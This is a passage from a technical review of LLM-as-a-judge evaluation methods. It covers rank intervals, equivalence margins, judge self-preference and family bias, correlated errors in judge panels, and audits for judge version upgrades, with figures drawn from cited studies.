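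Whether two candidates share a rank can depend on what is resampled. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as independent observations, each model had its own rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. When they treated the prompt wordings as the observations, the models were again clearly separated, even with only 57 wordings. The small number of subjects therefore does not explain the overlap. The models' relative strengths vary more between subjects than between wordings.

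With judged benchmarks, as with MMLU, which has an answer key, the evaluator must choose whether to resample whole topics or single prompts. If the prompts are grouped by topic and the claim is that a model writes better answers in general, the evaluator should resample whole topics. Resampling single prompts supports only a narrower claim about the topics in the benchmark.

### "No difference shown" and "shown to be equivalent"

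Candidates in a tie class are not necessarily equally good. A developer could tie with the leader by testing on so few prompts that no difference would show. To claim that two candidates are equivalent, the evaluator has to choose beforehand the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then show that the true difference is smaller than this margin. The usual test checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level on each side.

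The table uses a margin of 2 points and treats each row as a single planned comparison.

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −0.3 to 6.3 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | Equivalent |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 6 | 2 | 2.7 to 9.3 | Different by more than the margin |

A and B, in the first row, share a tie class, but the data are compatible with A being 6 points better. The third row shows that a difference can be statistically clear but too small to matter in practice, which is common on very large benchmarks.

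The margin has to be chosen before the results are seen, because any two candidates count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. A and B would pass with a margin of 6.5 points. Showing equivalence within a sensible margin also takes far more data than most benchmarks have. If A and B were truly equal, an 80% chance of showing it with a margin of 2 points would require a standard error of about 0.7, which would take between eight and nine times as many prompts.

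Neuhof and Benjamini use a margin of 2 percentage points differently, to test whether one model leads another by *more* than the margin. This prevents tiny differences from producing separate ranks. But failing to detect a lead of more than 2 points does not establish that two models are within 2 points of each other. Neuhof and Benjamini also describe the models as almost equivalent in the MMLU subject of virology because the tests found no significant differences. With 100 questions, such tests could easily miss a gap of several points.

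The distinction matters most for a claim such as "our cheaper model matches our best one". To support that claim, the developer has to show that the cheaper model is worse by no more than a stated amount. Sharing a tie class doesn't show this.

### Near ties can depend on which questions are included

A bootstrap measures how much a ranking would vary across random samples from the same mix of prompts, but not how it would change with a different mix. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested the effect of changing the mix on five benchmarks, with models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. All five benchmarks have exact answers and use no LLM judge, so any change in the order comes from the questions.

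Some questions favor one model family. For example, Qwen models may answer a question correctly more often than Llama models of similar overall ability. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the smallest such differences, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using models from one group of owners and ranked models from another group. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix.

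The overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.95. But among models from different families, many pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places.

| Benchmark | Near ties reversed, selected half | Near ties reversed, typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
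| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the selected half reversed 17 to 29 percentage points more near ties than a random half did. WinoGrande was the exception, perhaps because it has only 1,267 questions, so any half of it reorders close pairs. No model family gained consistently across benchmarks, so the results do not suggest that current benchmarks favor one developer.

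Most of these near ties would probably have shared a tie class anyway. Even on MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, two models that differ on 30% of the questions have a paired standard error of about 0.46 points, so a gap of less than one point would rarely remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study adds a reason not to rely on such a gap even when it does remain significant. Judged benchmarks also depend on the choice of prompts, so they are probably vulnerable too, but results from tests with answer keys don't show how large the effect would be.

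### Winners without a score gap

Pairwise judging can make a negligible difference look decisive. Suppose A's answers deserve 8.05 out of 10 on every prompt and B's deserve 8.00. A very precise judge that has to pick the better answer will pick A's every time, giving A a 100% win rate. The win rate measures how consistently the judge prefers A, but not by how much. If the answers are equally good, a judge that has to pick one will base its choice on something else, such as position or length.

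*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports such a gap between the two formats. Its two judges regularly picked winners, but the average difference between their scores for the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale. Neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. This evidence is limited because a judge could have good reasons to prefer one model on some questions and the other on the rest, and those preferences would cancel in the overall comparison. The scores also averaged about 9.3 and 9.4, so the 10-point cap may have hidden real differences.

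A cleaner test is to show the judge two copies of the same answer. The only correct verdict is a tie, so any preference must come from the judge or its setup. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls this error dark current, after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

Most judges in the study did well on ordinary text. Two Qwen models, each with a neutral and a strict prompt, showed no false preferences in 102 pairs of identical answers. Zero errors in 102 pairs still allows a true rate of up to 2.9%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b made two errors with the neutral prompt, so its upper limit was 6.0%, and the study required less than 5%. An evaluator who sees no errors needs at least 59 pairs to rule out a rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

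Blank answers should be tested separately. Llama 3.1 8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but it picked a winner in all 80 comparisons where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Combining the results gives an error rate of 67%, which would wrongly suggest that the model picks winners between identical ordinary answers.

Judges can pass the identical-answer test and still pick a winner between two answers that are different but equally good. In an exploratory test, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same checklist of requirements in different words, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders.

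| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Winner in only one order | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges had called a tie on every pair of identical text. If the evaluator always uses both orders, the position preferences cancel because each answer wins once, but the 27 consistent preferences of Qwen2.5 14B remain. If they all favored one candidate's style, that candidate would win up to 73% of comparisons against an opponent that met the same requirements. Some of these preferences may be legitimate, since two answers can meet the same checklist and differ in clarity. To avoid that ambiguity, Usami and colleagues also used pairs of different programs that gave the same output for every input in a defined set. Three newer judges called a tie on all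 96 pairs, in both orders and with both prompts.

A judge that called every pair a tie would also pass these tests, so the evaluator has to check that the judge can find the better answer when there is one. Qwen2.5 32B had perfect results on identical answers with both prompts, but it chose the correct answer in 82% of comparisons with the neutral prompt and only 59% with the strict one. The drop came mainly from ties, which rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. Usami and colleagues point out that the strict prompt might have made the judge more cautious or worse at telling answers apart. An evaluator would need an equivalence test planned in advance to claim that the judge's ability was unchanged.

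Evaluators can test how a leaderboard handles ties by entering one model twice under different names, with separately generated answers. If the ranking procedure regularly ranks the two entries differently, its criterion for a shared rank is too strict.

### The judge's order and the true order

Rank intervals calculated from a judge's scores describe the uncertainty in the judge's ranking, and the true ranking can lie outside them. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that when the scale has three or more grades, even unlimited data without ground-truth labels may not reveal the true order.

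Suppose a judge grades two candidates from 1 to 3. Candidate X gets a 1 on 10% of its answers, a 2 on 80% and a 3 on 10%. Candidate Y gets those grades on 30%, 40% and 30%. Both average 2.0. If the judge marks half of all true 3s down to 2, Y is better, with a true average of 2.3 against 2.1. If it instead marks half of all true 1s up to 2, X is better, with a true average of 1.9 against 1.7. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so judging more answers can't settle which candidate is better.

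With only two grades, this ambiguity disappears if the judge has a positive J and the same error rates on every candidate. The second condition fails easily, as the experiments on shared calibration showed. Vossler and colleagues recommend calculating the ranking under several plausible assumptions about the judge's errors. If two candidates' order changes with the assumptions, the evaluator should give them the same rank, however narrow the sampling intervals are.

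### Do users need a single order?

Users can reasonably choose between two models whose intervals overlap, because choosing a model requires less evidence than publishing a claim about it. Suppose A leads B by 3 points, or 1.5 standard errors. If the two seemed equally likely to be better beforehand, A is better with a probability of about 93%, so choosing A is sensible if they cost the same and are otherwise equal. If B costs half as much, the user may reasonably decide that an uncertain 3-point gain is not worth the higher price. A table that simply ranks A first and B second hides that choice.

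A shortlist is often more useful than a full ranking. Mogstad and colleagues show how to construct a set that contains all the truly best candidates with 95% confidence. In their example of five areas, only one could be the best, but four could be among the top two. For a user who wants the best of A, B and C, the shortlist is A and B, because C is clearly worse than A. The user can then choose between them by price, speed or a trial on their own tasks.

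A leaderboard can list candidates by score as long as it also prints their rank intervals. When only one candidate can win, as in a competition, the organizers can announce a tie-break rule in advance or collect more data on the contested pair. If A's true lead over B is 3 points, separating them with 80% probability would take about 4.5 times as many prompts. If the true lead is 1 point, it would take about 40 times as many, and a tie-break on price would be far more practical.

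## Does the ranking depend on the judge's model family?

A rank interval shows how much one judge's ranking might change with different prompts or another run, but not whether another judge would rank the same answers the same way. Judges from one developer or model lineage form a judge family, and they may share training data and errors, so the ranking could depend on which family the evaluator chooses.

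### Four judges and one set of answers

Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models judge the same answers from ten candidates. The table gives Kendall's tau between each pair of rankings.

| Judges compared | Same family? | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.42 | Not completed |
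| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.56 | Not completed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.78 | Not completed |

Noise between runs can't explain the disagreement between Gemini and the two Sonnet judges on Arena-Hard, because re-running any one of the four judges gave an average tau of at least 0.90. But with only ten candidates, the tau of 0.42 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

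A judge's model family is a poor predictor of which other judges it agrees with. On Arena-Hard, Gemini agreed with Claude Haiku more closely than any two Claude judges agreed with each other. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini agreed most closely with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, based mostly on how developers position their own models or on public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight of those also held in every run of the other judges that evaluated them. This test is strict, since an ordering fails if a single run contradicts it. If an ordering only has to hold in a majority of each judge's runs, 13 hold for Gemini and 10 hold for all the judges.

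Of the three orderings lost under the majority rule, only one splits the judges by family. Gemini ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. In the other two cases, the Claude judges disagreed with each other.

The Arena-Hard results have a serious weakness because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers, by a conservative count. If some judges penalize unfinished answers more than others do, their rankings will differ for reasons unrelated to model family. This could affect both the lowest tau and the disagreement over Gemini and Qwen. The limit hardly affected AlpacaEval 2, where every tau was at least 0.87.

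*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored office work from 32 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it use tools, then had other judges rescore the same files. Stronger judges generally gave lower scores, so the paper advises against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. The best and worst systems mostly kept their places, but the middle of the ranking changed most, especially for files shown to the judges as images.

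### Telling the explanations apart

A result can depend on the choice of judge because judges may use the scale differently, favor their own outputs, favor outputs from related models, or share errors with other judges. A judge may also give related models higher scores because those models are better.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different use of the scale | One judge scores every candidate higher, or every candidate lower, than the other judges do |
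| Preference for own outputs | After allowing for severity, a judge scores its own answers higher than unrelated judges do, but treats its relatives' answers as they do |
| Preference for related models | The judge also gives extra credit to answers from related models |
| Errors shared across judges | Judges from several families agree on verdicts that ground truth contradicts |
| The related models are better | Unrelated judges and ground truth also put them ahead |

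Judges from other families can't always settle the last case. Suppose models from a strong judge's family write better proofs, but weaker judges from other families can't detect the difference. The strong judge will then seem biased toward its own family when it is only more accurate. The evaluator needs ground truth to rule this out.

### From self-recognition to controlled tests

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that LLM judges can recognize their own outputs and tend to choose them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes that work as the first strong evidence of self-preference. It also warns that a high win rate for a judge's own answers doesn't prove bias, because a strong model may write better answers.

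*Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a gold judgment, a trusted estimate of an answer's quality, from the score the judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives itself 8 and the gold judgment is 7, the difference is 1. The difference would also be 1 for a judge that is one point too lenient with everyone, so the evaluator should calculate it for other candidates' answers too.

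Questions that the judge can't answer correctly need a different comparison. A model that gives a wrong answer as a candidate may make the same mistake as a judge and approve it, but it would probably approve the same answer from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from a model of similar ability. If a judge prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones 60% of the time, and the other model's wrong answers 55% of the time, only the extra 5 points count as self-preference.

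*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how judges rank their own medical answers with how other judges rank those answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the other judges did, even after the study adjusted for the answer's position and the judge's generosity. Removing the rubric did not weaken this effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced it, so hiding the names offers little protection.

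In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score models' selections instead of their writing, so writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and severity. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had made it.

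These results suggest that much of the preference in ordinary evaluations comes from the text, and that authorship labels can add a separate bias. The two studies disagree about the effect of revealing the author, possibly because Chae and colleagues used the labels "self" and "other" without naming a model. A judge given a model's name may not treat it as its own.

### Related models and shared training data

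*Play Favorites* (2025) controls for answer quality statistically and estimates self-preference and family preference separately. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models showed almost no such effect, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but they could still change a ranking because all the candidates had high scores.

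Other evidence on families is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a family effect, but its calculation includes judges ranking their own answers, so it can't show whether judges also favor related models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the win rate each judge gave smaller models from its own family with the win rates other judges gave those models. The Gemma judge's rate was 3.8 points higher and the Llama judge's was 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge's was 2.8 points lower.

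*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that can read images. It measured how much each of four Qwen-based models favored each of the others, and 9 of the 12 results were positive. If each sign were a coin flip, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence that judges favor models from their own family. The paper also found that LLaVA-1.5, an older image model, tended to favor two successors that inherited much of its training process.

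The LLaVA result resembles preference leakage, in which a judge favors candidates trained on text written by the judge or a related model. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, so this link can exist between models from different companies. But the successors may also be better. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on examples from model X and the other on examples from model Y, then have X and Y judge both copies. If each judge prefers the copy trained on its own examples, a difference in quality can't explain both preferences.

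### Crossing judge families with candidate families

In a crossed design, judges from several families all score the same answers from candidates in several families. The evaluator can then estimate a judge's preference for its own family X by comparing it with an unrelated judge:

preference for X = (X's lead over other candidates, according to judge X) − (X's lead over the same candidates, according to an unrelated judge)

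The other candidates should be unrelated to both judges. If one judge is harsher than the other by a constant amount, the difference cancels because each bracket uses only one judge. If X's answers are better and both judges detect this, that advantage cancels too.

In a small example from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents built on four language models described circuits inside neural networks, and two judges scored the quality of the descriptions.

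| Model behind the agent | Score from the GPT-5.4 judge | Score from the Gemini 3.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The GPT-5.4 judge scored its own model 0.10 lower than the Gemini judge did, but it also scored Claude 0.09 lower, so the 0.10 gap alone doesn't show a bias against itself. A better estimate compares each judge's own model with the average of Claude and Qwen, which are unrelated to both judges. GPT-5.4 led that average by 0.045 under its own judge and by 0.105 under the Gemini judge, so its estimated self-preference is −0.06. The same calculation for Gemini gives +0.03.

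On a second measure, task accuracy, the estimates are +0.08 for GPT-5.4 and +0.03 for Gemini. GPT-5.4's estimate changes sign between the two measures, which fits the paper's conclusion that neither judge consistently favored its own family. The averages don't show how uncertain these estimates are. Measuring that would require resampling the individual tasks.

Candidates from a third family are needed to separate two judges' preferences for their own families. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to decide whether models had refused requests, most of them for help with research misconduct. The judges agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI's models a refusal rate 0.98 percentage points higher than Claude did, and Anthropic's models a rate 0.10 points higher. The 0.88-point difference is the sum of GPT-5.5's preference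 for OpenAI's models and Claude's preference for Anthropic's. These two figures alone can't show how much comes from each judge, but the responses from four other developers' models could.

The design also needs more than one model per family to separate self-preference from family preference. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never score their own outputs, so any preference it finds is for other models in the judge's family. The paper also records the probability each judge assigns to the text of each answer, then checks whether controlling for that probability changes the estimated family preference. If the preference shrinks, part of it may come from judges favoring familiar text.

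Ground-truth labels for a sample of the answers would show which judge is wrong when judges from two model families disagree. They would also show whether a judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between candidates, which can invalidate applying the same correction to all candidates.

### Leaving one family out

A simpler check is to remove one judge family at a time and rank the candidates again. If a candidate's place depends on judges from its own family, it will drop in the ranking when those judges are removed. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard results, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks ahead of Qwen3-235B when Gemini is the only judge and behind it when the Claude models are the only judges.

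The evaluator should average the judges' scores within each family before averaging across families. Otherwise, a panel of three Claude models and one Gemini model would mostly reflect the Claude models' verdicts.

An analysis that drops a judge family has to drop it for every candidate. Excluding only the judges related to each candidate puts the candidates on different scales. In the circuit example, Gemini leads GPT-5.4 by 0.12 under one judge and by 0.09 under the other. If each model is scored only by the judge from the other's family, GPT-5.4 gets 0.58 from the lenient judge and Gemini gets 0.60 from the harsh one. The lead shrinks to 0.02 because the judges differ in severity.

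If the ranking stays the same whichever family is removed, it doesn't depend on any single family. It could still be wrong if all the families make the same errors.

### Why agreement within a panel is weak evidence

Suppose m judges each have an error variance of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

s(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

If each judge's error has variance s and the errors are independent, the average of three judges has an error variance of s/3, or 0.33s. If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0.6, the variance is s(1 + 2 × 0.6)/3, or 0.73s. The typical error is then only 14% smaller than a single judge's, instead of 42%. Adding more such judges can't reduce the variance below 0.6s, and any bias that all the judges share would add to the error.

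The same formula gives a panel's effective size, the number of independent judges that would provide the same precision:

effective size = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also find that real panels are equivalent to far fewer independent judges than they contain.

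| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.21, implied by the effective size | 3.5 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the labels, because every judge that gets a mislabeled item right is counted as wrong.

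Choosing judges from different families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, which used its panel to check labels for online shopping data, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. At those correlations, three judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and three from different families to about 1.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that family did not generally explain the shared errors. Family mattered more on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but the panel's effective size there was still about 3.4.

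Asking one judge several times can add even less. Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from single judges on LLMBar at temperature 0.7. The correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Yang and colleagues predict a jury's accuracy with a statistical model in which the probability of a correct vote varies from item to item. When votes on the same item are highly correlated, the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on others, so a majority vote rarely changes the result. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three independent votes would be right 89.6% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.7, the statistical model predicts only 80.5%. On LLMBar, its predictions had a median error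 of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would be if their votes were independent.

Two judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, visual scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rank correlation of 0.87. In a separate audit of 24 visual outputs, Sonnet's scores correlated at −0.26 with human scores. The sample is small, but the 95% interval, roughly −0.6 to 0.2, is far below the correlation between the two judges.

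A panel's consensus therefore needs an outside check before it can serve as ground truth. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used several models to set the correct verdicts for 750 cases based on patient records, and checked a sample of these verdicts against clinicians' blinded reviews.

Human labels can also help an evaluator choose the judges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained models to predict when each judge would agree with experts, then selected and weighted the judges for each item. They report that these juries agreed with people more than fixed juries did. But the method predicts each judge's reliability separately, so two judges that make the same mistakes can both receive a high weight.

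### Rankings of judges also change

The best judge depends on the benchmark, so an evaluator can't easily replace a panel with a single judge. Norman and colleagues report in their abstract that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but their results show a largest move of 15, by Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd on MT-Bench to 13th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

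On MT-Bench, 5th and 17th place differed by only 0.035 in kappa. On JudgeBench, kappas for the same set of judges varied more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88, so a low rank there is less likely to be noise.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used. They say Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but by their own figures it was fourth at best on RewardBench, only 0.001 behind third place. Yang and colleagues also found no overall winner, as judges from three developers led on their four datasets.

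A judge's family also doesn't reliably predict its quality. On JudgeBench, the kappas of OpenAI's judges ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.69 for GPT-oss 120B. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002), while Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the largest biases. Evaluators should therefore compare individual judges on labeled answers from the task the claim is about.

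## How long does a judge's validation last?

A judge's validation lapses when any part of its configuration changes, and model versions change often. OpenAI's dated releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are seven weeks apart. Providers also withdraw old versions. During Sunkavalli's essay audit, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the American ones.

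A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested six upgrades on three datasets of paired answers. Three upgrades moved to a larger Qwen3 model, within a range of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and three moved to the next release of MiniMax M2. Only two of the 18 tests showed a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. None of the nine MiniMax tests was significant even before correction, and the largest difference among these was 2.2 percentage points.

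Two versions of a judge with the same accuracy may not be interchangeable. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they can still disagree on up to 40% of them. Their average scores can also differ. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same essays, and the average score changed in every pair. The changes ranged from a drop of 133 points out of 1,000 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6) to a rise of 125 (Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite).

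### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model version v of a judge as a function that turns an item x into a score:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v combine them, b_v adds a constant, and the increasing function g_v converts the result into a score. An upgrade can move the scale's origin by changing b, reorder items by changing the relative weights in w, or reduce the resolution by flattening g.

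Suppose the old judge gives soundness a weight of 75% and novelty 25%. The last three columns show the scores from three possible successors.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Origin moves | Order changes | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| R | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

If only the origin moves, adding one point to every old score makes the old and new scores comparable. If the two weights swap, P and R, which both scored 7, now score 5 and 7, so no conversion of the old score can produce both. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the items are varied enough, a single increasing conversion exists only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. Conversion also can't help if the judge gives everything a 7.

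Nobody observes z(x), so the data can show what kind of change occurred but not which weights changed. The model is also a simplification, because it assumes that both versions assess the criteria identically. In two of the three families Zhang and Yang studied, most large score changes came with a change in the defects cited in the judges' written reasons, so the versions probably assess some items differently too.

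### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score research proposals drawn from machine learning conference submissions. They fixed the exact model weights, so no provider could alter a judge during the study. They used 48 proposals as an anchor set, a fixed group of items to score again whenever the judge changes. The remaining 300 proposals formed the pool.

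| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation of clean and flawed anchors | Tau between versions | Top 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

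The shifts are in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the difference between the average scores of clean and flawed proposals, divided by the spread within the groups.

The Qwen upgrade mostly shifted the whole scoring scale. The new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 standard deviations respectively.

Gemma 4's average shift on the pool was small, with an interval that includes zero, but its shifts within each third of the pool were much larger. It was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the strongest. A constant correction would be wrong for all three groups. Even switching to a better judge can therefore make old and new scores impossible to compare. Gemma 4 was probably the best of the six judges, since its scores correlated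 at 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. It failed at turning its assessments into scores. Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. On 48 short programs, half of them with a bug, the same version worked normally, and its most common score covered only 31% of verdicts. Checking the upgrade on code would therefore not have revealed the problem with proposals.

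The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is less dependable. Running Mistral 3.1 a second time changed 38% of its top 30%. Zhang and Yang's comparison with this noise also implies totals of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, which differ from those in the table. Tie-breaking may explain Mistral's discrepancy, because 86% of pairs are tied and the tie-breaking rule therefore decides most of the selection. The concentration of scores on one value is much firmer evidence of the collapse.

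Differences in background knowledge don't seem to explain the gaps. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16), and irrelevant facts narrowed it by at least as much.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version grades anything important. Their anchors are 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. Both versions score them, and the evaluator checks for three problems in order:

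1. **Resolution.** If more than half of the anchors get the same score, or the separation is below 0.30, withhold the new judge.
2. **Order.** Have each version score the anchors again, to see how well it reproduces its own ranking. If tau between the versions is lower than both of these test–retest values, rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. **Origin.** Count how often the versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, which was 6 in the study. If they do so on more than 10% of anchors, calibrate the old scores to the new scale, for example with isotonic calibration.

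The order check allows for noise. If two versions differed only by random variation, they would agree with each other about as well as each agrees with itself across repeated runs.

Zhang and Yang's thresholds are proposals, set by convention and written down after they had seen data from the three upgrades. Qwen's two versions reproduced their own pool rankings with taus of 0.70 and 0.68, and tau between them was 0.61. Applied literally, the order check would therefore require rescoring, yet Zhang and Yang treat Qwen as a case for calibration. A gap of 0.07 may be too small to justify rescoring, and the check would be more useful with an interval or a minimum gap. The resolution check can also be too strict. Mistral 3.1 would fail it with a reworded prompt because it gave 60% of anchors the same score, even though it separated clean from flawed proposals reasonably well (1.17).

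The choice of anchors matters as much as their number. About 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the full audit's verdict for working judges, as long as they were deliberately chosen to include both clean and flawed items. With eight anchors chosen at random, the separation could not be calculated in 62% of draws.

### Two tests on commercial judges

Zhang and Yang then fixed the thresholds and tested them on two upgrades that had not been used to set them. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors. Its separation was healthy at 3.11, but the two versions disagreed about whether an anchor passed in 12.5% of cases, so the verdict was to calibrate. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than the smaller V4 Flash by 0.42 standard deviations, with a separation of 2.12 and 16.7% disagreement, and the verdict was the same. Because the two newer judges moved in opposite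 directions on the same proposals, it is not safe to assume when planning that a newer judge will be harsher.

The GPT verdict was uncertain on the anchors alone. The two versions disagreed on 6 of 48 anchors (12.5%), with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 25%, which includes the 10% threshold. Zhang and Yang resolved this by having both versions score 220 proposals from the pool. Scores there shifted by 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%, so the anchor results had been in the right direction but had badly understated the change. Calibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%, but it could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because an increasing conversion never puts a lower score above a higher one.

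These tests covered only the resolution and origin checks. On the anchors, tau between the two GPT versions was 0.85, lower than each version's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Under the order check, the evaluator would therefore have had to rescore before reaching calibration. For DeepSeek, Zhang and Yang tested only the diagnosis and did no larger rescoring to confirm it.

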